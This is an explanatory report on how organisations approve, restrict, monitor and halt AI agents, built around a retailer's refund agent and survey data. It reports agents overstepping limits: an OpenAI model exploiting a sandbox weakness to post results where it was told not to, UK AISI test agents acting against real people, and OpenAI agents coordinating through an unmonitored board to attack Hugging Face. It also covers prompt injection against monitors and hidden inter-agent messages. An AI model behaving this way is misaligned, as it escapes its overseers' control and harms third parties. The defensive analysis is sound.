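Other businesses are also uneasy about their approval procedures. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million in North America, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Pogorelec, who reported the survey in November 2026, names no sponsor but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy. The report paraphrases the survey questions. They covered five kinds of AI, including chatbots and prediction tools, so the answers are not specifically about agents.

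Of these respondents, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The same share wanted faster authorisation, and 91% of those people (about 79% of all respondents) also said approval and control needed to be more effective. These two aims conflict only if every request has to go through the same procedure. In addition, 45% of respondents believed their staff used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability, which casts some doubt on how much output validation achieves.

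### Does oversight wear reviewers down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the view that testing before launch and checking the final output both miss some failures, so someone must judge the agent's actions as they happen.

Overseeing an agent requires attention, knowledge of the task and understanding of what the agent is doing. Automation reduces all three. The overseer gets less practice at the work, follows it less closely and sees long runs of correct actions that make checking seem pointless. This leaves the overseer badly prepared for a rare, serious failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

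Mitchell and colleagues note that developers often train models on human feedback. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent, and a developer treats those approvals as successes, training could favour confident, easily approved summaries. They describe this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured it.

There is decent evidence for the short-term part of the argument. One piece is the decline during Anthropic's sessions. Another comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. One success may have been enough to make people relax, but the second figure is only a hint because it comes from just six participants.

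Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in open-source projects over several months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also made 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

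Yu and colleagues think reviewers commented less out of habit rather than justified trust. But the agents were updated during those months, and reviewers would also have had less to comment on if the updates had improved the code. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The evidence that people lose skills over years is weaker. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from people describing their own experience. Supervising agents could well have the same effect, but few people have done it long enough to tell.

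People can clearly get better at overseeing agents. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Mitchell and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in doubting that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle.

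Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They accept that these help, but point out that tired people do not read them closely and that a convincing explanation can increase misplaced trust. The experiments on summaries described below largely support them.

They also reject the idea that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such a system and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes do the wrong thing.

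### Where people are still worth their cost

Automated checks can outperform human reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Having the testers review the commands it allowed would have caught only six of the 116 it missed. These results make it difficult to justify relying on a person instead of an automated check for routine prompts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This result points in the same direction but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

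The case for human review is stronger when an action is hard or impossible to undo. In its March results, Anthropic reported that the automated check let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to tidy up a set of changes does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. The person who made the request can say in seconds whether they meant to allow that, but more computing power would not give the check this knowledge.

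Such decisions are also fairly rare. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's February sample appeared irreversible, though the sample leans heavily towards software work, where people can undo most changes. Nearly all the refund agent's important actions, by contrast, are payments. For the retailer, the size of the possible loss is a better test of which actions need approval than reversibility alone.

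A delay for human review matters little compared with a serious loss. If an agent proposes closing a customer's account or sending $5,000, a second opinion is worth a ten-minute wait. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

But the commands in its experiment were also dangerous, and 86% of testers approved them. The approval rate was already 83% early in a session. Requiring human approval for important actions is therefore not enough if the request looks like the previous thirty. Important requests have to be few and look different from routine ones.

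### What makes review work better

Risk-based routing sends people only the cases that need human review. Under Anthropic's automated check, for example, an agent needs no approval to read files or to edit those inside the project folder, where the user can reverse changes. Most other actions go to a second AI model, which blocks those that look dangerous and prompts the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and calls in the user. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the system wrongly blocked 0.4%.

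The retailer could similarly use better triggers than the refund's size. It could send a case to an employee when a customer has more than one recent order, or when the product in the complaint differs from the product in the refund. Under either rule, an employee would have reviewed the $90 toaster refund, which was below the $200 limit.

Letting users write their own permission rules worked badly in Yan's experiment. Participants could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for people who were asked to approve every action, but they blocked roughly 20 percentage points less overreach. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Fewer prompts therefore don't necessarily lead to more careful answers. If an organisation never wants an agent to take a certain action,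 it should forbid that action instead of asking an employee each time.

Making actions easier to undo also helps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and deletions that go to a recycle bin. If the retailer held every refund for an hour, an employee watching the live screen would have a real chance to stop the toaster refund, and customers would hardly notice the wait.

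Limiting reviewers' workload is sensible but largely untested with agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest compulsory breaks, rotating people between tasks and sharing long shifts. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking the work of anyone who gives many approvals in a row. Testers in Anthropic's study did worse after 50 prompts, which supports short sessions. But they caught only 17% of dangerous commands even when fresh, so rest would solve only a small part of the problem.

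Better summaries of an agent's work save time, though they have not clearly improved accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. But the published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Those who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, but the extra confidence is a reason to test a new display before relying on it.

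The content of a summary also seems to matter. In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the displays. But participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes a process look reasonable. On the retailer's screen, a note such as "Assumed the customer meant the toaster order" would be more useful than a diagram of six completed steps.

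Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. An employee would read the complaint, pick the order and only then see which one the agent had chosen. This prevents the agent's answer from influencing the employee's and makes any disagreement obvious immediately. But it takes almost as long as handling the refund by hand, so the retailer could do it only for the largest payments and a small random sample of the rest.

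## How do organisations limit what an agent can do?

Reviewers miss many mistakes, so organisations also use software to restrict what an agent can access and how much it can change. If the online retailer's refund agent cannot access payroll files, the retailer doesn't have to rely on a reviewer to catch it opening one. These restrictions don't improve the agent's judgement, but they limit the harm when that judgement fails.

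### How an agent gets access

Before the refund agent can send a customer $40 for a broken kettle, four things have to happen:

1. The retailer creates an identity for the agent, such as "refund-agent-1", in the system that also lists its employees.
2. The agent's software receives a credential, usually a secret key or token, which it uses to prove that identity.
3. The retailer sets permissions for the identity, such as reading orders and sending refunds.
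4. The agent makes a tool call. The language model proposes the refund, the software around the model sends the request with the token attached, and the payment system accepts or refuses it.

The model can only propose an action through a tool call. Ordinary software in the payment system approves or rejects the proposal, and it never reads the customer's message.

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) describes what happens when a tool requires permission. The tool rejects any request without a token and should indicate which permissions, called scopes, the agent's software needs to request. The software then gets a token from an authorisation server, where a user may have to approve the access, and must send that token with every later request. If the agent tries something the token doesn't cover,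 such as changing an order when it may only read orders, the tool should reject the request and name the missing scope.

The standard also ties each token to one tool. A malicious scheduling tool could not use the token it received from the refund agent to request money from the payment system, because the payment system must reject tokens meant for other tools. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this protection depends on the authorisation server supporting it.

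But authorisation is optional in MCP. A company can follow the standard and still connect its agent to a tool that requires no token, so an agent's use of MCP is not evidence that its access is limited. When a tool runs on the same computer as the agent, the specification leaves the software to get credentials from its environment, and those credentials may allow far more than the task needs.

### Whose identity the agent uses

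Many agents have no identity of their own. They work through an employee's account, or through a key that several programs share. Borrowed access makes an agent harder to limit:

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Name in the payment records | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | What the retailer has granted it | refund-agent-1 | Cancel its token |
| An employee's account | Everything the employee can reach | The employee's | Lock the employee out too |
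| A shared key | Everything that any program using the key needs | The same for every program | Cancel the key and stop all the programs |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that each agent have a separate identity with its own keys. An agent can still act on behalf of a particular user, which the Model Context Protocol supports. If an employee asks an agent to find a contract, the employee's access rights are a sensible upper limit on what the agent may open. The agent should get a token that covers part of the employee's access instead of the employee's password.

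A survey asked 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Of these, 54.5% required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, 32.2% had the rule but enforced it inconsistently, and 3% said their agents shared or inherited credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran the survey for *Agents Without Guardrails*, a report it produced for Cequence Security, which sells security software for agents.

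Those answers are probably too optimistic. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* concludes that most agents lack distinct identities. Among EMA's respondents, 47% had no reliable inventory of the agents they were answering about.

Credentials are often old-fashioned as well. In a survey of 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 44% used or planned to use static keys, which stay the same until someone changes them, for their agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments, which is consistent with many agents using borrowed accounts. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

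### Least privilege

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) recommends holding agents to this standard, just like employees. The difficult part is deciding how narrow the access should be. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can see the meetings of everyone in the company when it needs only those of the person who asked.

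A narrow set of permissions would let the refund agent read the orders of the customer it is dealing with, read the refund policy and send refunds. The agent would not be allowed to edit orders, see other customers' addresses or change its own limits.

The simplest restriction is read-only access. Cybersecurity Insiders asked 1,253 cybersecurity professionals which internal systems their AI tools or agents could write to, in a survey for the cloud security company Netskope. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026) has these answers:

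| System | Share whose AI can write to it |
|---|---|
| Online productivity and collaboration tools | 53% |
| Email | 40% |
| Customer data platforms | 27% |
| Code repositories | 25% |
| Cloud infrastructure | 13% |
| Identity providers | 8% |
| None (read-only) | 29% |

The question covered AI tools in general, so a writing assistant that edits a shared document would count, which makes the top row less worrying. The 8% figure for identity providers is more serious because these systems hold accounts and permissions. An agent that can write to one may be able to widen its own access, and then no other permission limits it.

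An agent with read-only access can still leak data. If a refund agent can read every customer's address, a prompt injection might get it to include one in a reply.

### Credentials that expire

Organisations can also limit how long permissions last. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is finished, and separate credentials for sensitive actions, issued only when the agent needs them. If someone found the refund agent's credential in an old error report, a static key would still work, but a 15-minute token would have expired. Expiry protects much less against an attacker who controls the agent's software, because that attacker can keep requesting new tokens.

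Regularly replacing credentials is still fairly uncommon. In March 2026, the consulting firm BCG and the expert network GLG surveyed 302 security chiefs, and 31% appear to have been using secrets management and token rotation. Only 13% had governance in place for non-human identities, which include agents.

Expiry is especially useful for agents that everyone has forgotten. *New Cequence & EMA Research*, a press release from the survey's sponsor, Cequence Security, says that 31% of agent pilots "have been paused indefinitely, discontinued, or abandoned", and that many left behind credentials that nobody cleaned up. But the 31% is a share of survey respondents, about 63 people, not of pilots. According to TechInformed, EMA asked what had happened to most of the pilots that did not reach production; 19% of respondents said their organisation had paused them indefinitely, and 12% said it had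 formally discontinued or abandoned them. The share of all pilots that were paused or dropped could be quite different.

The number of those pilots that still have working credentials is unknown. EMA's report says "many", but neither the press release nor the coverage gives a figure. Some plausibly still have them, since people rarely clean up after a project that is only "paused". If the retailer's tokens expired by default, an abandoned pilot would lose its access even if everyone forgot about it. The retailer would still need to delete the agent's identity, because the agent's software could otherwise request new tokens.

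### Approved tools and sandboxes

A list of approved tools is useful partly because agents choose tools by reading their descriptions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions, and that a tool can send instructions back to the model. A retailer's agent might therefore choose a fake tool described as "the fastest and most reliable way to issue refunds" and receive harmful instructions from it before the tool had accessed any of the retailer's data.

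In EMA's survey, 14% of organisations let agents connect to outside tools and data through MCP without restriction. Most of the others used an approved list, but only 49% of those had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it. The lack of a dedicated team is less alarming than Cequence suggests, because a retailer with four approved tools hardly needs one. The retailer still needs someone to notice when a tool changes owner or adds new functions, because a list of names won't show either change.

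Cybersecurity Insiders found that only 8% of organisations had policies governing MCP, which is hard to reconcile with EMA's result. The findings may differ partly because EMA surveyed only organisations deploying or evaluating agents, while 10% of organisations in the larger Cybersecurity Insiders survey prohibited agents and 34% confined them to experiments.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's software can access only certain files and open only certain network connections. This works very well for agents that write and run code, because a coding agent that deletes everything in its sandbox has destroyed only a copy. The retailer could use a sandbox to open the photos and documents that customers attach to complaints, so that a malicious file could not spread to the order database.

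A retailer that runs its refund agent in a sandbox must still let the agent reach the payment system, and every wrong refund will go through that connection.

### What a spending cap prevents

For payments, the retailer needs limits on amounts. On a normal day the agent sends 2,000 refunds worth about $53,000, going by the averages in the earlier review calculation (100 refunds averaging $150 and 1,900 averaging $20). Suppose also that the payment account holds $2 million and the system can process one refund a second. The most the retailer can lose in a day is the smallest of three amounts:

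largest daily loss = min(account balance, daily cap, cap per refund × number of refunds)

| Limits enforced by the payment system | Largest loss in a day | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | One refund empties the account |
| $200 per refund | $2 million | 10,000 refunds of $200, in under three hours |
| $200 per refund, 2,000 refunds a day | $400,000 | Every refund is wrong and at the maximum |
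| $200 per refund, $80,000 a day | $80,000 | 400 refunds of $200 |

A cap on each refund does not limit the worst-case loss on its own. The earlier figure of $400,000 assumed that the agent issued its usual 2,000 refunds, but an agent stuck in a loop might issue more, and a thief with its token would. A rate limit, which restricts the number of requests in a given time, brings the worst-case loss back down to $400,000, and the daily cap cuts that by four-fifths, to $80,000.

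The $80,000 daily refund cap is about 50% above a normal day's total. A lower cap would reduce the possible loss but would block legitimate refunds more often, for example after a product recall. An attacker could also use up the cap on purpose to make real customers wait.

If the cap resets at midnight, a thief who starts just before then can take the $27,000 left over from a normal day and the next day's $80,000 in about nine minutes. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period avoids this.

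Neither cap checks whether a refund is right. The payment system could do some of that by comparing each request with the order. It would refuse to pay back more than the customer paid, to refund the same item twice, or to send money to a card other than the one used for the purchase. The table shows how the three limits deal with different failures:

| Failure | $200 per refund | $80,000 a day | Match with the order |
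|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds $9,000 instead of $90 | Stops it | Lets it through | Stops it |
| A thief with the token sends refunds to a new card | Allows many small ones | Stops them at $80,000 | Stops them all |
| The agent misreads the policy and sends 1,000 extra refunds of $20 | Lets them through | Lets them through, since the day's total is only $73,000 | Lets them through if the customers paid that much |
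| The agent refunds a $90 toaster when the $40 kettle was broken | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through, since the customer did buy a toaster |

Small errors can add up to more than the single large loss that the caps are meant to limit. If 1% of refunds (20 a day) are wrong and each wastes the full $26.50, the retailer loses $530 a day. The caps would not catch these errors, and over a year they would cost about $193,000, more than twice the loss on the worst day under both caps. Only better testing, review of samples or a better agent will reduce these losses.

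### Checking each action as it happens

Checking that a refund matches its order is an example of runtime authorisation, which allows or refuses a request based on its details. A permission such as "may send refunds" is too broad for this, because it covers both correct and incorrect refunds. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows the scopes (permissions) a tool requires to depend on the contents of a request, so the payment tool could require a special permission for amounts above $200.

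Who makes a request can matter as much as what it asks for. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent that installs security updates can write to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider is not in the IT group authorised to request this. A runtime check on the insider's group membership could block the deletion, but narrowing the agent's permissions could also prevent it and would be simpler.

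The agencies recommend that a central service check every request. This lets the retailer change the rules in one place, but a failure of the service affects every request. The retailer therefore has to decide beforehand whether to stop refunds when the service is down, and for payments like these it probably should.

TechInformed reports that 34% of EMA's respondents said their organisation checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it tried to act. Another 38% relied on periodic policy reviews, and 21% on standing permissions, which stay in force until someone changes them. With 202 respondents, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the 34% is roughly a third. The wording could be misunderstood, because most systems check a token on every request anyway, but standing permissions don't include a check on the circumstances.

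In another survey, by Cybersecurity Insiders, a third of organisations also said they could prevent at least some risky AI actions, such as deleting a code repository, before they happened. That third consists of 9% that said they could do so reliably, the figure the report emphasises, and 24% that said they could prevent some actions. The survey also found that 31% enforced their AI security policies mainly through written rules that rely on people to comply, while 23% blocked violations in real time.

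### Why the limits hold when the model fails

Prompt injection has no complete remedy, and CyberScoop reports that some companies admit there may never be one. That is the best argument for setting limits outside the model. A payment system can reject any refund over its limit, whether the refund agent requested it because of an injected instruction or by mistake. A line in the agent's instructions saying "never refund more than $200" doesn't offer the same assurance, because it works only if the model follows it.

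One way to lose this advantage is to let the agent change its own limits, which the Australian Signals Directorate says organisations should prohibit. Some companies seem relaxed about this. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in a 2026 survey by the security company Illumio, 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision.

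The other mistake is to let an agent get around its restrictions through a different agent. The refund agent may have no permission to edit orders, but that restriction does little if it can ask an order-management agent that trusts it to make the edits. This is the confused deputy problem again. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker who takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent can alter contracts and approve payments. A deployer judging an agent's access has to count everything the agent can get other systems to do.

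### Why permissions widen

Restricting an agent's access also limits the useful work it can do. Suppose the refund agent can't open the courier's delivery records, and 3% of complaints depend on them. Staff then have to handle 60 cases a day, which takes five hours at five minutes each. A manager will eventually ask, reasonably, why the agent can't look at the records itself.

Apono, which sells access-management software, found that 98% of cybersecurity respondents said security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope, according to 24x7 Magazine's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds*. Respondents could say yes even if the only effect was one extra meeting, so the figure shows that limits hinder projects to some extent, but not how much.

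Each new permission may be reasonable, but people have little reason to remove old ones. Under MCP, when a tool refuses a request for lack of permission, the agent's software asks for a new token that covers the missing scope and all the scopes it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing access it still needs, but permissions pile up unless the authorisation server or a person trims them. The retailer could make every extra permission expire after 30 days unless someone renews it, or remove any that the agent hasn't used.

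Many organisations give agents broad access at first and hope to narrow it later. Only 33% of EMA's respondents said new agents got just the access their task required, while 38% gave broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. Yet 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, so at least 61% were confident without limiting new agents to what they needed. A few may have good reason to be, if their reviews remove unnecessary access. In an interview for *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), however, Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio said that organisations plan to lock agents down once they understand them better, "but that day rarely comes".

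Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets also suggests that agents' authority is growing. According to Zorz, 70% of organisations let AI do things that "would have required human approval a year ago". This result is better known in a shortened form, that 70% let agents act without human sign-off. A company that now lets its agent reset passwords but still approves every payment would be counted in the 70%. The figure shows that most organisations have relaxed some approvals, but it doesn't show how many approvals remain.

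In the same survey, 69% thought limiting what AI can access mattered more than trying to predict every threat, but only 25% named explicitly permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Respondents could name only two controls, so some of the 69% may instead have chosen containment from outside the AI, which also limits access and was among the most popular options. Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into separate zones, therefore goes too far in presenting the result as a failure to act on a sound belief. Still, 26% said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval in the past year, so at many organisations the limits either did not exist or did not cover every route.

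## How do organisations monitor and stop a running agent?

Permissions and spending caps still allow many mistakes. They would not stop the online retailer's refund agent if it misread its policy and sent 1,000 extra $20 refunds in a day. Customers seldom report refunds they weren't owed, so the retailer has to notice the problem itself and then stop the agent.

### Four activities called monitoring

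Organisations use the word "monitoring" for activities that protect them in very different ways:

| Activity | What it needs | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Recording actions | Software that writes down every tool call, and storage the agent can't alter | Nothing at the time, but it helps staff trace and repair the damage |
| Watching cost and performance | Running totals for spending, speed and completed tasks | Runaway bills and long breakdowns |
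| Detecting unusual behaviour | A description of what is normal or forbidden, and someone to answer alerts | Further harm, if the response is quick enough |
| Blocking an action automatically | A checkpoint between the agent and the tool, and a test that runs before the action | The blocked action |

Suppose the policy error began at six on Friday evening. On Monday, recording would give staff a list of everyone the agent had overpaid. A performance dashboard might look better than usual, because an agent that pays everyone closes complaints quickly. Detection could alert someone on Friday night. An automatic block could stop the payments, but only if its test covered that kind of error.

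According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review. An alert that triggers neither only records what happened. In Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their environments*, 24% of organisations log an agent's out-of-scope actions and 11% block them. Both groups could truthfully say that they monitor their agents.

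UK AISI had to improve its monitoring in 2026 after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access before resuming most of its testing.

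### What to record about each refund

An audit log should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct what the agent did. Here is an invented entry for the case in which a customer complained about a $40 kettle and the agent refunded a $90 toaster:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Customer 48213, logged in, at 14:02:11, about a cracked kettle |
| Which agent acted? | refund-agent-1, with the versions of its model and instructions |
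| What did it read? | The complaint, order 7731 (toaster, $90) and version 12 of the refund policy |
| Which tool did it call? | The payment system, to refund $90 on order 7731 |
| What changed? | $90 went to the customer's card, order 7731 became "refunded" and a reply went out |
| Who approved it? | No employee; a rule allowed it because it was under $200 |

The fuller entry lets staff see the cause, which is that the agent never opened the kettle order, whereas a payment record alone would show that the agent sent $90 successfully. Staff can also search the log for every other case in which the complaint and the refund concern different products.

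IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) describes a useful log as including the systems an agent accessed, the information it read and the actions it took. The information it read is easy to leave out, but if the refund agent leaked a customer's address, the retailer would need to know which addresses the agent had seen.

The software around the model should write the log from the actual tool calls, because the model's own account of its work may be wrong. The agent should not be able to edit the log. The log should also include refused requests, because an agent that keeps trying to open payroll files has a problem even if every attempt is refused. When one agent hands a case to another, both should record the same case number.

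Storage rarely limits what organisations can log about an agent. A retailer whose agent handles 2,000 refunds a day, at 20 kilobytes per log entry, needs about 40 megabytes a day. Privacy is a bigger problem, because a log with full copies of everything the agent read becomes a second customer database. The retailer can reduce that risk by logging order numbers and policy versions instead of the full orders and policies, provided it keeps the originals.

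### How monitors flag trouble

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, such as one that alerts staff whenever the agent refunds the same order twice. Rules work quickly and cost little to run, and staff can see why an alert went off. But they catch only problems that somebody thought of beforehand, and most of them check one action at a time.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argues for considering an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as each one. In an example from its own research, it told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The instructions of the public project the model was working on asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post there. Many of the steps in such an effort could look like ordinary troubleshooting when viewed one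 at a time.

Statistical alerts compare the agent's activity with its usual pattern. The refund agent sends about 83 refunds an hour. If they arrived at random, the hourly count would typically differ from the average by about 9, the square root of 83. An alert for any count above 110, three times that far from the average, would go off by chance about once every three weeks.

The policy error would add about 42 refunds an hour, raising the count to 125, so the alert would probably go off at the end of the first hour, after $840 of wrong refunds instead of $20,000. This simple alert can catch an error that all the spending caps would miss.

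Refunds come in bursts, for instance after a holiday sale, so the retailer would need different normal levels for different hours and seasons. The toaster mistake would never trigger this alert, because a wrong refund counts the same as a right one.

A second AI model could catch that mistake by reading the case much as a person would. It might recognise that a toaster is not a kettle even if nobody had written a rule about it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

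OpenAI monitors its own agents in several layers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes monitors that read a model's reasoning before it acts, and classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) that examine its internal state. Suspicious cases go to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI says the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

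The retailer may be able to afford that. If running the refund agent cost 10 cents a refund, or $200 a day, an extra 20% would be $40. Wrong refunds cost the retailer about $530 a day, so the monitor would have to prevent only about 8% of those losses to cover its computing cost. However, OpenAI's 20% comes from research with very capable models, and a customer-service monitor could cost proportionally much more or less. The calculation also leaves out the cost of staff to answer the alerts.

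### False alarms and missed errors

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of normal actions, 2,000 actions a day will produce about 20 false alerts. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many real problems it finds:

share of alerts that are real = problems caught ÷ (problems caught + false alerts)

Suppose 20 refunds a day are wrong and a monitor catches half of them. If it also raises 20 false alerts a day, staff get 30 alerts, a third of which are real. An equally accurate monitor for token theft, which might happen once a year, would raise about 7,300 false alerts for every theft. Staff will have dismissed thousands of alerts by the time a token is stolen, and may well dismiss a real one too.

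Most monitors have a setting that trades missed errors against false alarms. The figures here are invented, and assume that an employee spends five minutes on each alert:

| Setting | Wrong refunds caught, out of 20 | False alerts a day | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: flags 90% of wrong refunds and 10% of correct ones | 18 | 198 | 18 hours |
| Medium: flags 50% and 1% | 10 | 20 | 2.5 hours |
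| Strict: flags 20% and 0.1% | 4 | 2 | 30 minutes |

Checking every refund for 30 seconds would take staff 17 hours, and handling the alerts from the sensitive setting would take longer. The strict setting takes little staff time but misses four out of five errors. The medium setting looks sensible for catching wrong refunds, but a retailer worried mainly about rare thefts would want a much stricter one.

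The number of false alerts also depends on which actions the monitor checks. If the refund agent makes four tool calls for each refund, checking every call means checking 8,000 actions a day, which produces 80 false alerts at the same 1% rate. Checking only payments cuts this back to 20.

Some agents take very few actions that need the strictest checks. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team running Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The agent only reads information in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can put approval steps on the rest.

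That agent's work also suggests a way to cope with alerts, which is to have an agent gather the evidence while a person makes the decision. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent checked the competing explanations and gave the engineer on duty a diagnosis within 14 minutes. The engineer then decided what to do. This is one case, chosen by a team that sells AI tools, so it doesn't show how often such diagnoses are right, but the approach could plausibly reduce the five minutes per alert.

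Requiring two monitors to agree would reduce false alarms further. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate and they make mistakes independently, both will flag the same normal action only 0.01% of the time, or once every five days at 2,000 actions a day. But if each monitor catches half the errors, the pair will catch only a quarter. The same unusual complaints may also confuse two AI models, and false alarms will then fall by less.

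It helps to require stronger evidence for more disruptive responses to an alert. A retailer whose agent issues refunds can hold one refund for an hour on weak evidence, even 20 times a day, because the delay does little harm. Stopping the whole agent that often would make it useless, so a stop should need stronger evidence, such as a refund count far above normal or a payment to an unknown card.

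### What AI monitors can miss

AI monitors are promising, but organisations should be wary of relying on them alone. UK AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Taylor and colleagues report that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team expected. They base this conclusion on the institute's tests of advanced models before their release.

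A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends on the agent writing that reasoning in a form the monitor can follow, and on the text matching what the agent does. Reid and colleagues note that some oversight techniques depend on features of current models that may not last. They are also concerned that agents could hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, and that communication between agents could drift into a form people can't read.

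Prompt injection is a more immediate problem for the retailer. The monitor may have to read the same customer message as the agent, so an attacker can include instructions for the monitor too. Giving the monitor only the order and the payment request would protect it, but then it would have no access to the customer's complaint about a kettle.

Monitoring also can't detect problems in activity it doesn't cover. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had worked together for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its highest-risk work, and it has since widened its monitoring. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, described closely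 watching agents' logs as a basic part of monitoring them.

The institute's findings matter most for very capable agents that might work around their monitors. A refund agent usually fails by making plain mistakes, which show up in its payments whatever its reasoning looks like. The retailer can use ordinary software to compare each payment with the order, and an AI monitor to catch some of the remaining mistakes.

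### How to stop an agent

An agent's work passes through several systems, so switching it off takes more than one step. For the refund agent, a sensible order would be:

1. Pause the payment queue. Refunds that the agent has requested but the payment system hasn't sent will stay put. This is quick, and staff can easily undo it after a false alarm.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials. This also stops a thief who has copied the token. It works cleanly only if the agent doesn't share its key with other programs.
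3. Halt the agent's process, meaning the running software that sends requests to the model and carries out its tool calls.
4. Find out what the agent did and reverse what can be reversed.

The retailer needs to both halt the process and revoke the token, because a thief can keep using the token after the process stops, and the agent can keep telling customers that their money is on its way after the token is revoked. Some systems restart a halted program automatically, so staff also have to turn that feature off.

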